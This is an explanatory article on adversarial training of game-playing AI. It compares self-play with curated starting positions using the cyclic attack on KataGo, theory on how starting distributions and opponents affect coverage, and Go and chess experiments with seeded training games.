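# Self-play versus curated starting positions in adversarial training: compute, coverage and domain knowledge

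## Self-play, starting positions and adversarial training: what is being compared

Developers use adversarial training to make an AI system harder to defeat. They expose the system during training to opponents or situations that make it fail, and it learns from the failures. To find these failures, developers can train a second system, an attacker, purely to beat the first, and have the two play each other. Or people who already know of a weakness can write down situations that bring it out and start training games from there. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing directly against an attacker teaches less per game than starting from hand-picked positions, but scales better and needs no expert knowledge of the domain.

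They wrote that sentence to justify a design choice and did not compare the two methods with equal resources, so it is more an informed opinion than a result. Much of the relevant evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs far stronger than any human turned out to have a weakness that a beginner could avoid.

### How a Go program learns from its own games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty, an empty point touching the group. Whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that nobody found good hand-written rules for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn, at first from records of human games and later from self-play, in which an agent plays copies of itself and learns from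 the results.

The standard self-play recipe is AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied it to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), using no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. The network's weights start out random, so its early outputs are useless.

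Before each move the program searches. It grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and on its way down the tree it always takes the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimate over the positions already explored below that move, P(c) is the network's probability for it, n(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all the alternatives, and k is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the other favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines in this way before making a move, and more visits mean stronger play.

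The search ends with its own set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends with a result *z*: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the estimate towards the actual outcome, the middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term, where c is a constant, keeps the weights small. The updated network plays the next games. Its more accurate predictions improve the search, which then gives the network better move probabilities to train on.

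Nearly all the compute goes into producing games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to play them and 64 newer ones to train the network.

KataGo, the open-source program at the centre of the Go experiments, uses the same method with improvements. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reported that KataGo overtook a leading rival after 19 days and 4.2 million games on about 27 Nvidia V100 graphics processors. That is about 513 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one such processor running for one day. Training continued for years afterwards on volunteers' computers. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022 played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human somewhere above 128 visits.

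### Strong on average, weak in places

Self-play produces data about the positions that two copies of the same program reach when both try to win. If both copies misjudge a shape in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake, and if the shape is rare, the training data hardly contain it. If a program misplays a kind of position that comes up in one game out of ten thousand, its average results barely suffer, but an opponent who can steer every game towards that position wins nearly every time.

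Wang and colleagues' attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it lost to amateurs. On a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and settled at the rank of a novice. These results are a counterexample to other researchers' argument that skill in real games becomes more and more transitive towards the top, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. There was also a theoretical reason to expect Go programs to be harder to exploit, because idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

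### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues call the program under attack the victim and the program they trained to beat it the adversary. Their training method, victim-play, modifies the AlphaZero loop so that the adversary plays against a copy of the victim with fixed weights. The adversary learns only from its own moves, because it should exploit the victim, not imitate it. When its search reaches the victim's turn, it uses the victim's network to choose the move. The attacker therefore needs to be able to run the victim but never sees its weights.

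An adversary with random weights loses every game against a superhuman opponent, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo playing without search. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later version, and then to the latest version with more and more search visits.

Their first successful attack exploited passing. In Go, two passes in a row end the game. An adversary trained for only 20 GPU-days learned to bait a victim that played without search into passing while the victim was behind on points. The team then added a rule that stopped the victim from making any pass that could still change the outcome, and training a new adversary against this patched victim produced the cyclic attack.

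The adversary builds a small group of Go stones that looks lost, and the victim surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, annotated one such game in *Game analysis*. By move 9 the victim, playing with 1,600 visits, estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. The adversary started its small group at move 20, and from move 74 it spent more than a hundred moves on the encirclement. Until move 189 the victim could have saved the ring with moves that a person with a few months' experience might find, but it did not play them. In another game, with 4,096 visits, the victim's estimate of its chances fell from 91% at move 248 to under 1% on its next turn, rose above 99%, and collapsed twice more before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. KataGo's creator, David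 Wu, suggested that programs of this kind struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, which are very rare in normal games.

The final adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo playing with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that training it took about 10% of the compute used to train the victim. More search helped the victim, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Pelrine learned the method from the game records and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary had therefore found a strategy that a person could understand, rather than a fragile sequence of moves, and a person who understands an attack can also write down positions that contain it.

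### Four ways to train, and what separates them

The word "self-play" covers several different arrangements, and so does "adversarial training". Four procedures are easy to confuse.

| Procedure | Who plays | Where games begin | Whose weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play from the normal start | The current network, on both sides | The usual opening, with some random variation | The one network's |
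| Self-play from curated positions | The current network, on both sides | For a chosen share of games, a position that a person wrote or selected | The one network's |
| Training against a frozen adversary | The victim against a fixed attacker | Usually the normal start | The victim's only |
| Co-training | Attacker and defender, each in its current version | The normal start, or a seed prompt for a language model | Both |

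Seeding means starting a share of games from curated positions. When the positions come from a known attack, Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. KataGo's developer adopted it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. In these games, the network plays both sides from the dangerous position, with no adversary involved, and has to work out by search both how to capture the ring of stones and how to save it.

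Training against a frozen adversary reverses the roles of victim-play, so the victim learns while the attacker stays fixed. Iterated adversarial training alternates the two, and Tseng and colleagues ran it for nine rounds. In co-training, both sides learn at once, so each faces an opponent that keeps changing. Papers on language models usually call this self-play as well, although the attacker and the defender have opposite jobs and may be separate networks. In the Go experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Tseng and colleagues, one side is always frozen during each attack or defence run.

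Positional adversarial training is itself self-play from different starting positions, so "self-play or curated positions" describes the choice poorly. A developer can choose the starting position and the opponent independently. A live adversary could, in principle, start in the middle of a game. Tseng and colleagues change both at once, comparing self-play from curated positions with games against an attacker from the normal start. If one method does better, either change could be responsible.

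Even self-play from the normal start can include deliberate variation. In the training run that Wu described, the network sampled the opening moves of each game from its raw move probabilities, for about 14 moves on average on a full-sized board. About 5% of games were handicap games, in which Black gets extra moves at the start. In another 5%, the program considered between three and ten random moves at an early point, played the best of them and continued from there. Wu wanted to train KataGo on positions that strong players would never reach, mainly so that amateurs could use it to analyse their own games. These methods widen the range of starting positions without anybody choosing one, but they did not prevent the cyclic weakness.

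One method can also supply positions for another. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that produced cyclic positions, and people then turned its games into curated positions for KataGo's training. Anyone estimating the resources that curated positions require has to decide whether to include those used to train the adversary.

### Compute, coverage and domain knowledge

The claim about sample efficiency concerns the number of games, but developers pay for compute, and a large saving in games can come with a much smaller saving in compute. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary trained on fewer than 2% as many games as its victim but used about 14% as much compute, they estimate, because late in training it played victims that searched tens of thousands of positions before each move.

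There is good reason to believe that a network learns more per game from curated positions. In Pelrine's annotated example, the encirclement began at move 74 and the decisive mistake came at move 189. A victim that learns by playing the adversary from an empty board must play all those moves to reach one lesson, whereas a seeded game can start a few moves before the mistake. Tseng and colleagues also point out that self-play yields twice as many usable moves, because the network trains on both sides' moves instead of only its own. Neither point shows how large the advantage is.

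For attacks, a convenient measure is the relative cost:

relative cost = adversary's training compute ÷ victim's training compute

The adversary's training compute as a share of the victim's depends on how both are estimated. Wang and colleagues estimated 2,223 GPU-days for the adversary and at least 15,881 for the victim, a ratio of 14%. Tseng and colleagues later raised the victim's figure to 21,681 GPU-days to account for heavier search late in KataGo's training, which lowers the ratio for the same attack to 10%.

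The numerator depends on whether one counts marginal or total compute. Most later adversaries had a warm start, meaning that training began from the weights of an earlier adversary instead of random ones. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary for a further 1,155 GPU-days against a hardened KataGo network from May 2023. That is about 4% of the victim's 25,888 GPU-days, or 13% if the original adversary's training is included. The lower figure applies to an attacker who already has the earlier adversary. The same distinction applies to defence. If a training run is going to continue anyway, diverting a small share of its games to curated positions adds little compute, and the main loss is the ordinary games that these replace.

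An attack's compute as a percentage of the victim's training compute also means little without the win rate and the number of victim visits. The percentage is only an upper bound on the compute needed, since an attack that succeeds at 10% doesn't rule out one that succeeds with less. Tseng and colleagues note that at a win rate of one half this bound can never exceed 100%, because repeating the victim's own training produces an opponent of equal strength.

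Coverage is the share of the situations or attacks that matter which training reaches. It is much harder to measure than compute, because nobody has a list of all the attacks on a Go program, let alone on a language model. The usual substitute is to train a fresh adversary against the finished defence and see which attacks it finds. It may find a variant of a known attack, such as a ring of a different size with a different group inside it, or a different kind of attack, as the passing trick is from the cyclic attack. A method can cover one of these well and the other badly. Positions that experts write around a known weakness should cover its variants about as well as the experts can imagine them, but they have no obvious way of reaching a kind of attack that no one has seen. A live adversary could in principle find either, but it may just as well converge on the first attack that works.

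The two methods also differ in the domain knowledge they require. To curate starting positions, someone must know that a weakness exists, recognise it on the board and construct examples of it before the training meant to fix it. Training against a live adversary requires none of this in advance, but it does need a way to tell who won. The rules of Go provide one, while many other tasks have no equivalent.

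Yet "no domain-specific knowledge" is too strong even for Go. The cyclic attack appeared only after Wang and colleagues had recognised the passing trick and blocked it with a hand-written rule, based on a technical notion from Go about when territory is safe from any sequence of enemy moves. Tseng and colleagues kept that rule on when they trained adversaries against victims with fewer than 100 visits, so that the adversaries would not relearn the trick. With a live attacker, the expert's work comes later and there may be less of it, but somebody who understands the game still has to examine what the attacker finds and decide whether it is worth finding.

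## What theory says about where training games begin

An agent that learns by trial and error learns only from the situations it reaches. Its starting positions largely determine which situations it reaches, and therefore how many games it needs. Most of the theory concerns a single agent in an environment that does not react to it. Adding an opponent makes the requirements on starting positions much stricter. The main argument for relying on self-play also comes from game theory.

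### A task with one correct path

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each step the agent chooses between two moves, one of which is right. It gets a reward only if all 20 choices are correct. An agent that picks at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes (attempts from start to finish). Until the first success, the agent learns nothing because every episode ends without a reward.

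If training begins one step from the goal, the agent has one choice to make and needs two attempts on average to get it right. The start then moves back one step. The agent guesses the new choice, repeats the one it has learned, and again needs about two attempts. After 20 such stages, or about 40 attempts, it can do the whole task. Because most of these attempts are short, it makes about 420 moves in all, compared with about 21 million for the random agent if every episode runs its full length.

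Adding even one starting point achieves most of the reduction in attempts. If training can begin only at the start or the halfway mark, the agent needs about 2¹⁰ attempts to learn the second half and another 2¹⁰ to learn the first, or roughly 2,000 in total.

The example overstates the advantage of curated positions, though, because whoever set up the stages had to know all 20 positions on the correct path. In a task this simple, anyone who knows the positions also knows the moves. This is less of a problem in Go, where a person can recognise a position as dangerous without knowing the best reply.

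In many tasks a wrong move sets the agent back without ending the attempt, and random play does no better in these tasks. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a row of states with the goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. With 50 states, an agent acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Any method that learns only from its own current behaviour must run at least that long before it improves at all.

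Their other example has only two states and is closer to what happens in self-play. The agent starts out spending 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to do better in the first state, it stays there more, so it sees less of the second and learns less about it. The time it spends in the second state falls as low as one part in ten million, and its performance barely improves for a long time, although a better policy (a rule for choosing actions) exists. A Go program that plays itself has the same problem with ring-shaped groups, because getting better at ordinary positions gives it no more practice with those groups.

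Changing which states an agent visits can be enough to change how fast it learns. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested random resets that cut episodes short in three small tasks. The resets could speed up learning even though they changed only which states the agent visited and left everything it had learned intact.

### The distribution mismatch coefficient

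Kakade and Langford let training begin in states drawn from a distribution of the developer's choosing. Write μ(s) for the share of episodes that begin in state s, and d\*(s) for the share of its time that an optimal policy spends in s when it sets out from the normal start. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

D = max over all states s of d\*(s) / μ(s)

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) calls this the distribution mismatch coefficient. In the 20-step task, an optimal policy spends a twentieth of its time at each decision. D is therefore 1, its lowest possible value, if training starts are spread evenly over the 20 decisions, and infinite if training never starts from one of them.

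Suppose training has continued until the agent can find no change to its policy that would gain more than ε on average over the states it visits. A large gain may still be available in some state that it visits rarely, because the average hides it. If an optimal policy visits that state a thousand times as often as training does, the hidden gain counts a thousand times as much in the final result. Kakade and Langford's bound makes this precise:

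shortfall ≤ ε / (1 − γ) · max d\*(s) / d(s) ≤ ε · D / (1 − γ)²

The shortfall is how far the trained policy falls below an optimal one, measured from the normal start. The share of training time spent in state s is d(s), and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first inequality depends on all the states that training visits, however it reaches them. The second follows because starting a share μ(s) of episodes in s guarantees that the agent spends at least (1 − γ)μ(s) of its training time there.

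Agarwal and colleagues derive a similar result for the number of updates. For a basic method that repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction of steepest improvement, the number of updates that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of D. Starting positions that reduce D tenfold therefore reduce that number a hundredfold.

These results assume that the environment stays the same throughout and that the developer can start episodes in any state that μ includes. Kakade and Langford also assume a subroutine that reliably finds improvements where they exist. Agarwal and colleagues' count of updates assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state, which no neural network has. The bounds are also loose, since the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. They are more useful for showing what affects how much training is needed than for predicting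 the amount.

A large D does not prove that learning must be slow. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that seek out untried states solve tasks like Kakade and Langford's row of states in a reasonable number of steps. They also prove that a more refined update, the natural policy gradient, needs a number of steps that does not depend on D. But that proof assumes exact knowledge of how good every action is in every state, and an agent lacks this knowledge for states it never visits. When a model can only approximate those values, D multiplies the approximation error.

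Plain gradient methods do depend on where training games begin. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of states in which the policy gives the correct action less than a one-in-four chance at every step. The gradient then shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, even though the policy is far from optimal. So when training levels off, a developer cannot tell from the gradient whether the policy is nearly optimal or never reaches the states where it could improve.

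If μ spreads the starts evenly over all states, D is finite, but *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) bounds it only by the number of states, which is around 10¹⁷² in Go. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. Agarwal and colleagues go further, saying that guaranteeing a small D requires building μ from knowledge of the optimal policy. The theoretical guarantee therefore depends on the same expert knowledge that curated positions require.

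By the same mathematics, a modest share of seeded games can be enough. If a tenth of all starts are curated, each curated position gets a tenth of the weight it would have if all starts were curated, so D is at most ten times as large. The remaining starts can be ordinary games. Kakade and Langford recommend a mixture of this kind because a policy with limited capacity that trains only on unusual starts may do badly from the normal one.

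### When well-chosen starts still fail

In the 20-step task, each stage gives the agent a clear signal of whether its newest choice was right. Recent theory shows how important that signal is. In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, Li (2026) constructs tasks in which the starting distribution is excellent by the usual measure, because no policy visits any state more than four times as often as the distribution samples it. The set of policies available to the agent also includes an optimal one. Yet the number of episodes needed for learning still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

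Learning backwards from the end fails in this construction. The agent almost never sees the same state twice, so it has to learn from rewards alone. Episodes that begin in the second half of the task give a reward of one half or zero with equal probability, whatever the agent does, so they teach it nothing. In episodes that begin in the first half, the reward distribution differs only if the agent makes every remaining choice correctly, so these episodes help only an agent that already knows the correct choices for the second half.

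The classical remedy is to assume more about the policies themselves. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, an algorithm from 2003 that learns the last decision first and works backwards, much like the staged learner in the 20-step task. The algorithm's efficiency guarantee requires policy completeness, which means roughly that whenever the agent improves a policy in its set, the improved policy is also in the set. We probably don't know whether this holds for a neural network that plays Go.

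Better coverage helps only partly. Li also considers starts that cover every state reachable by a single move from any state. The 2003 algorithm still needs exponentially many episodes, because an error in the later decisions can multiply at each earlier step. Li's version learns blocks of steps at once by guessing within each block, so errors multiply only at the boundaries between blocks. With 100 steps it uses ten blocks of ten, and the exponent in the number of episodes it needs grows with the square root of the number of steps. Li proves that no algorithm can do fundamentally better under these assumptions.

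Go is much easier than these worst cases, because the fate of a large group usually decides the game and a start just before the capture gives a clear result. A milder version of the problem could still arise if the copy of the network attacking the ring can't finish the capture. The game then ends as though the ring had been safe, and training reinforces the mistake of treating it as safe. This is a reason to include positions very close to the capture, where a search can find the winning moves, along with positions from earlier in the attack.

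### What an opponent adds

When an agent acts alone, its training needs to cover the states that good play reaches. In a game, the opponent also affects which states are reached, and an attacker will steer the game toward states that training missed.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, work out exactly what a fixed set of recorded games must cover for a Nash equilibrium to be learned from it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. Data that covers an optimal policy is enough for a single agent, but in a two-player game the data must cover both the equilibrium itself and every case where one player keeps to it while the other plays any other strategy.

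The proof uses two tiny games whose payoff tables differ in one entry. The row player chooses a₁ or a₂ and wants a high payoff, and the column player chooses b₁ or b₂ and wants a low one.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| a₂ | 0 in the first game, 1 in the second | 0.75 |

In the first game the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁): the row player would drop to 0 by switching, and the column player would concede 0.50. In the second it is (a₂, b₂). Suppose the records contain every combination except (a₂, b₁). They look identical for both games and include the equilibrium of each. No algorithm can distinguish the games from these records, so in at least one game it outputs strategies where the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25. More records of the same three combinations do not help. Cui and Du note that the argument also holds when players take turns, as in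 Go.

They also prove that if the data do cover all one-sided deviations, an algorithm can approach the equilibrium, and the number of games it needs grows in proportion to a two-player version of the mismatch coefficient. The denominator is still how often the data contain a situation, but the numerator is now the most often any opponent could bring it about against equilibrium play.

Suppose the 20-step task were a game in which two players alternate, making ten binary choices each. One line of play would contain 20 decisions. If one player follows the equilibrium and the other plays freely, 2¹⁰ lines are possible. Counting these lines for both sides gives about 2,000, which is far more than one line but far fewer than the million possible games.

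Positions from a single attack therefore cover only a small part of what a robust defence needs, because they show one family of deviations against the program that the attacker trained on. An opponent with a different strategy leads the game to positions where the ratio may still be enormous. Even for the known attack, once training has changed how the victim plays, the attacker's best route to a ring may pass through positions that the old games never contained.

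Cui and Du's theorem concerns fixed records of play, so it does not apply directly to seeding, where a network plays on from a curated position and tries alternatives for both sides. Seeded self-play can therefore discover deviations near its starting positions, including some that the original attacker never used. It cannot be relied on to find deviations that branch off elsewhere or that both copies misjudge in the same way. A network may also need less coverage than the theorem implies, because it may learn a principle from a few rings and apply it to others. Theory of this kind does little to predict how far a network will generalise, so this has to be measured by experiment, including the experiments in which developers start games from archived positions.

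### What idealised self-play guarantees

Self-play is attractive because the opponent may be able to find every deviation, even if no person can list them all. There is a proof of this for idealised versions of self-play.

The oldest self-play method is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, players who each beat the opponent's last move cycle forever. If they respond to the average instead, the moves still rotate, but in longer and longer runs, and the average strategies approach playing each move a third of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) explains that the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss,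 and that a later variant keeps this guarantee even when the best responses are only approximate.

The positions in this process come from computing the best response, which means searching the whole space of strategies for whatever beats the current average. No person supplies them.

In practice, self-play departs from the ideal on both counts. The program mostly plays against its newest version and learns from recent games, instead of facing the average of its whole history. Heinrich and Silver tested the effect of this in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. Their method approached an equilibrium when each agent kept a representative sample of all its past best responses, but learning diverged when they replaced that sample with a sliding window of recent behaviour.

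Averaging over strategies is less essential in Go than in poker. A poker player has to mix strategies to stay unpredictable, while a game in which players take turns and see the whole board always has an equilibrium without randomness. In Go, self-play is more likely to fall short in finding the best response, because the program improves by searching around moves it already considers plausible. Its next version is slightly better but may be nowhere near the best response to the last one. The cyclic adversary is direct evidence of this gap, because it was a highly effective response to KataGo that years of self-play had not produced. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that realistic self-play need not converge. They also give the best practical argument for it, which is that self-play tends to find the easy exploits by itself and so leaves the program immune to them. On that view, the remaining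 weaknesses are the ones that are hard to reach from ordinary games.

The convergence proof also puts no useful limit on how long the process takes. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error in fictitious play shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/2) after t rounds, so that a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) refuted the conjecture with a ten-by-ten game in which the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3), however ties between equally good moves are broken. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then constructed, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player and an error that shrinks as t^(−1/k). With 20 actions, a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds, and with 76 actions it takes 100 million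 times as many. These are purpose-built games, and Go may be nothing like them, but convergence in the limit clearly doesn't guarantee a small error after a training run of practical length.

### Populations of opponents

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), described in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), is an attempt to bring practical training closer to the ideal. The method keeps a growing population of policies for each player, plays them against one another and records the average results in a table. It uses the table to compute a mixture, which sets how often each policy should appear as an opponent. It then trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats.

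Several older methods are special cases of this one, each with a different mixture. Putting all the weight on the opponent's current, still-learning policy gives ordinary simultaneous learning, and weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play. Using the equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, which eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game if every best response is exact. Earlier opponents stay in the population, so a new policy cannot succeed by forgetting how to beat them.

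Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium mixture may fail to generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They therefore give every policy in the population a minimum chance of being the opponent. This extends training to more of the game, but only to parts that some existing policy already visits.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Each new policy is a full reinforcement learning run, which may have to relearn basic skills from scratch, and the table of results grows with every addition. The number of rounds can also be very large. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) uses a game in which two players each pick a number and the higher one wins, with a bonus for being higher by exactly one. The solution is to pick the largest number available. But the best response to any population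 is to go one above its highest member, so double oracle climbs one step per round. If the players spell out their numbers in 20 binary digits, it needs on the order of a million rounds from a random start. Putting the largest number into the initial population would end the climb at once, so this is another case where a little knowledge about where to begin replaces a great deal of play. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice the algorithm usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

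Methods with stronger theoretical guarantees have not so far produced better results. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared methods descended from fictitious play and double oracle with generic policy gradient methods. It used five games in which it is possible to compute exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against each trained policy. Over more than 7,000 training runs, the specialised methods did not outperform the generic ones. All five games involve hidden information, so the result may not carry over to Go, which has none. Nobody can compute a perfect opponent for Go, so the same measurement isn't possible there.

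Training an adversary against a frozen Go program amounts to running the most compute-intensive step of PSRO once. That step trains an approximate best response to a population, which here contains only the frozen program. Positional adversarial training reuses the result.

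## Experiments that change the starting positions of training games

Several teams have changed where a program's training games begin while leaving the rest of its training mostly unchanged. Some wanted a stronger player, some wanted a program that could handle one very hard position, and one wanted a catalogue of situations in which an agent performs badly. None of them was defending against an attack. Only some of these experiments have a proper baseline.

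### A week on one Go problem

*Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. It starts from a partly filled board with Black to move, and the task is to find the score under best play by both sides. The solution involves a rare formation called a hanezeki and races between huge groups in which a single liberty can decide which group dies. Some early choices only matter a hundred moves later.

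Strong Go programs played problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyōron badly, probably because ordinary games almost never produce shapes like the ones in it. Thomas Redecker, who has studied the problem for years with two other amateurs, gives this explanation on their website, Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019). Reading more variations during the game helps less than one might expect, because it doesn't change how the network evaluates positions.

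In 2019 Wu trained KataGo on the problem itself and described the result on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. He continued his strongest network's self-play for one week on 28 GPUs, or about 196 GPU-days. That is nearly two-fifths of the compute used in the whole run that had produced the network, which took about 513 GPU-days.

About 70% of the training games began from the problem. The other 30% began from the normal start, to keep the network good at ordinary Go. Wu had first tried an even split, but games from the problem contributed too little data because they are short, since the board is already half full. About a sixth of the games from the problem began from its first position, and the rest began from positions inside its variations. Most of those positions came from Redecker's collection of human solutions, which held more than 18,000, and some came from lines the program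 favoured in the first few days.

Because variations branch, most positions in such a collection lie near the end of a line, where little is left to decide. Drawing evenly would have selected mostly these late positions. Wu therefore made the probability of choosing a position fall exponentially with its move number, so that every depth came up about equally often.

He gave the program only starting boards, without recommended moves or evaluations. He also set komi, the points White receives for moving second, to within about a point of the value that made the game even by the network's current evaluation, so that a single point could decide a training game. He made two smaller changes to the data by halving the window of recent games used for training and giving extra weight to positions where the search result differed most from the network's initial prediction.

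According to a rough timeline on Redecker's site, the network learned how the hanezeki works in the first day or two. For much of the middle of the week, it rated a complicated capturing race as so good for Black that White began to avoid the hanezeki within the first ten moves, often losing by five to ten points instead. It then found White's refutation and returned to the main line. It started to play the guzumi, an ugly-looking move that Redecker had discovered earlier, only in the last couple of days. That move changes the score by just a few points.

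By the end of the week the program had confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found and corrected some of their side variations. It also proposed three new moves along the main line. With these moves White wins by two points, or by one under Japanese scoring, whereas Black won by three in the best human solution. The network still misjudged some lines badly, and in others it had to search tens of thousands of positions before settling on the right move.

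The rediscoveries are weaker evidence of independent learning than they look. A game that starts 40 moves into a human solution builds on 40 human choices, even if nobody tells the program that those choices were good. The network learns the value of that position, and a search from an earlier position can then find the moves that lead to it. The three new moves are better evidence because they were not in the human solutions.

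Wu asked how well a program would do if it trained only from the problem's first position, and whether it would explore enough to avoid getting stuck. He did not run that comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much the 18,000 positions contributed. The midweek episode suggests that they mattered. While White was avoiding the hanezeki, games from the first position would have stopped producing it, but games that began inside the human variations still produced it, which presumably helped the network correct its mistake about the capturing race.

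### An expert who keeps supplying positions

A second project ran for much longer on far less hardware. In the forum thread *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Friday9i describes training on the same problem for 11 months with two consumer graphics cards, starting from a stronger KataGo network from June 2020. The process was in effect iterated adversarial training with a person as the adversary. Friday9i regularly sent the latest version to Redecker, who looked for positions that it misunderstood and sent them back as new starting positions. After the network learned these through self-play, Redecker found new weaknesses.

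In one case, the network made frequent errors just one move away from well-studied positions. Redecker's page *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) describes an exchange on the left side of the board that the players can also reach by a different order of moves. The usual order is better for White, so the other rarely came up in training. When the network played a series of games against itself from the rarer order, about half of them contained errors, and searching longer did not reliably reduce the number. Redecker had to find the mistakes by hand. Once the training data included those games, the next version played far better, though still not perfectly.

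By contrast, the network settled on its main line in less than four months, according to the home page of Igo Hatsuyôron 120. That line did not change in the next seven months, despite deliberate efforts to push the network into other lines. The solution is 205 moves long, and White wins by one or two points, depending on whether White is assumed to have captured a stone beforehand. White also won in the 2019 solution, but some details were different. For instance, the 2019 network delayed the guzumi much too long.

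Heavy training on special positions can also damage play elsewhere. Wu, KataGo's developer, wrote in his release note for the 2019 network that it was probably weaker than the standard one in normal games, though he had not tested this directly. The project's *Extra Networks* page describes a clearer case, a network trained for a few months only on 9-by-9 boards, with large trees of positions that the main networks had badly misjudged. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks at that size, but it can no longer judge other board sizes accurately. The 30% of ordinary games in Wu's training guarded against this kind of forgetting.

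### Chess puzzles

Constructed positions also cause trouble in chess. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on Penrose positions, artificial arrangements of pieces that people can often judge correctly but programs misjudge. In the original Penrose position, White can draw by moving the king to any neighbouring white square. A version of AlphaZero trained in a fast configuration could not tell these moves from the losing ones. It also failed on a second set of difficult puzzles.

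The researchers then let AlphaZero begin training games from the puzzle positions. Its move probabilities improved, as did its estimates of the result before and after search, and it did better on both sets. The learning method had stayed the same, so AlphaZero could have learned these positions earlier but had lacked practice on them. However, the researchers tested AlphaZero on the same puzzles it had trained from, so the improvement is little evidence that it would cope with a constructed position it had never seen.

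### The Flying Dagger

Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo routinely starts 14% of its self-play training games from custom positions that normal self-play rarely reaches. These games make it better at analysing human play and at handling tricky openings such as the Flying Dagger, a very complicated corner sequence that had troubled earlier programs.

An experiment designed for another purpose showed the effect of leaving such games out. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the cyclic weakness, so they trained their own Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Because they had no access to KataGo's special positions, they trained their program without them.

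To check the program's strength, the team commissioned games against two professionals, running it at 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points, but lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan. According to the commentary on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Li began the Flying Dagger at move 8, and the program made a substantial mistake at move 34 and two more at moves 36 and 38. By move 61 Li had a considerable advantage, which he kept. For the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the opening. The program offered it again at move 11, but Li declined, and the program won by four points.

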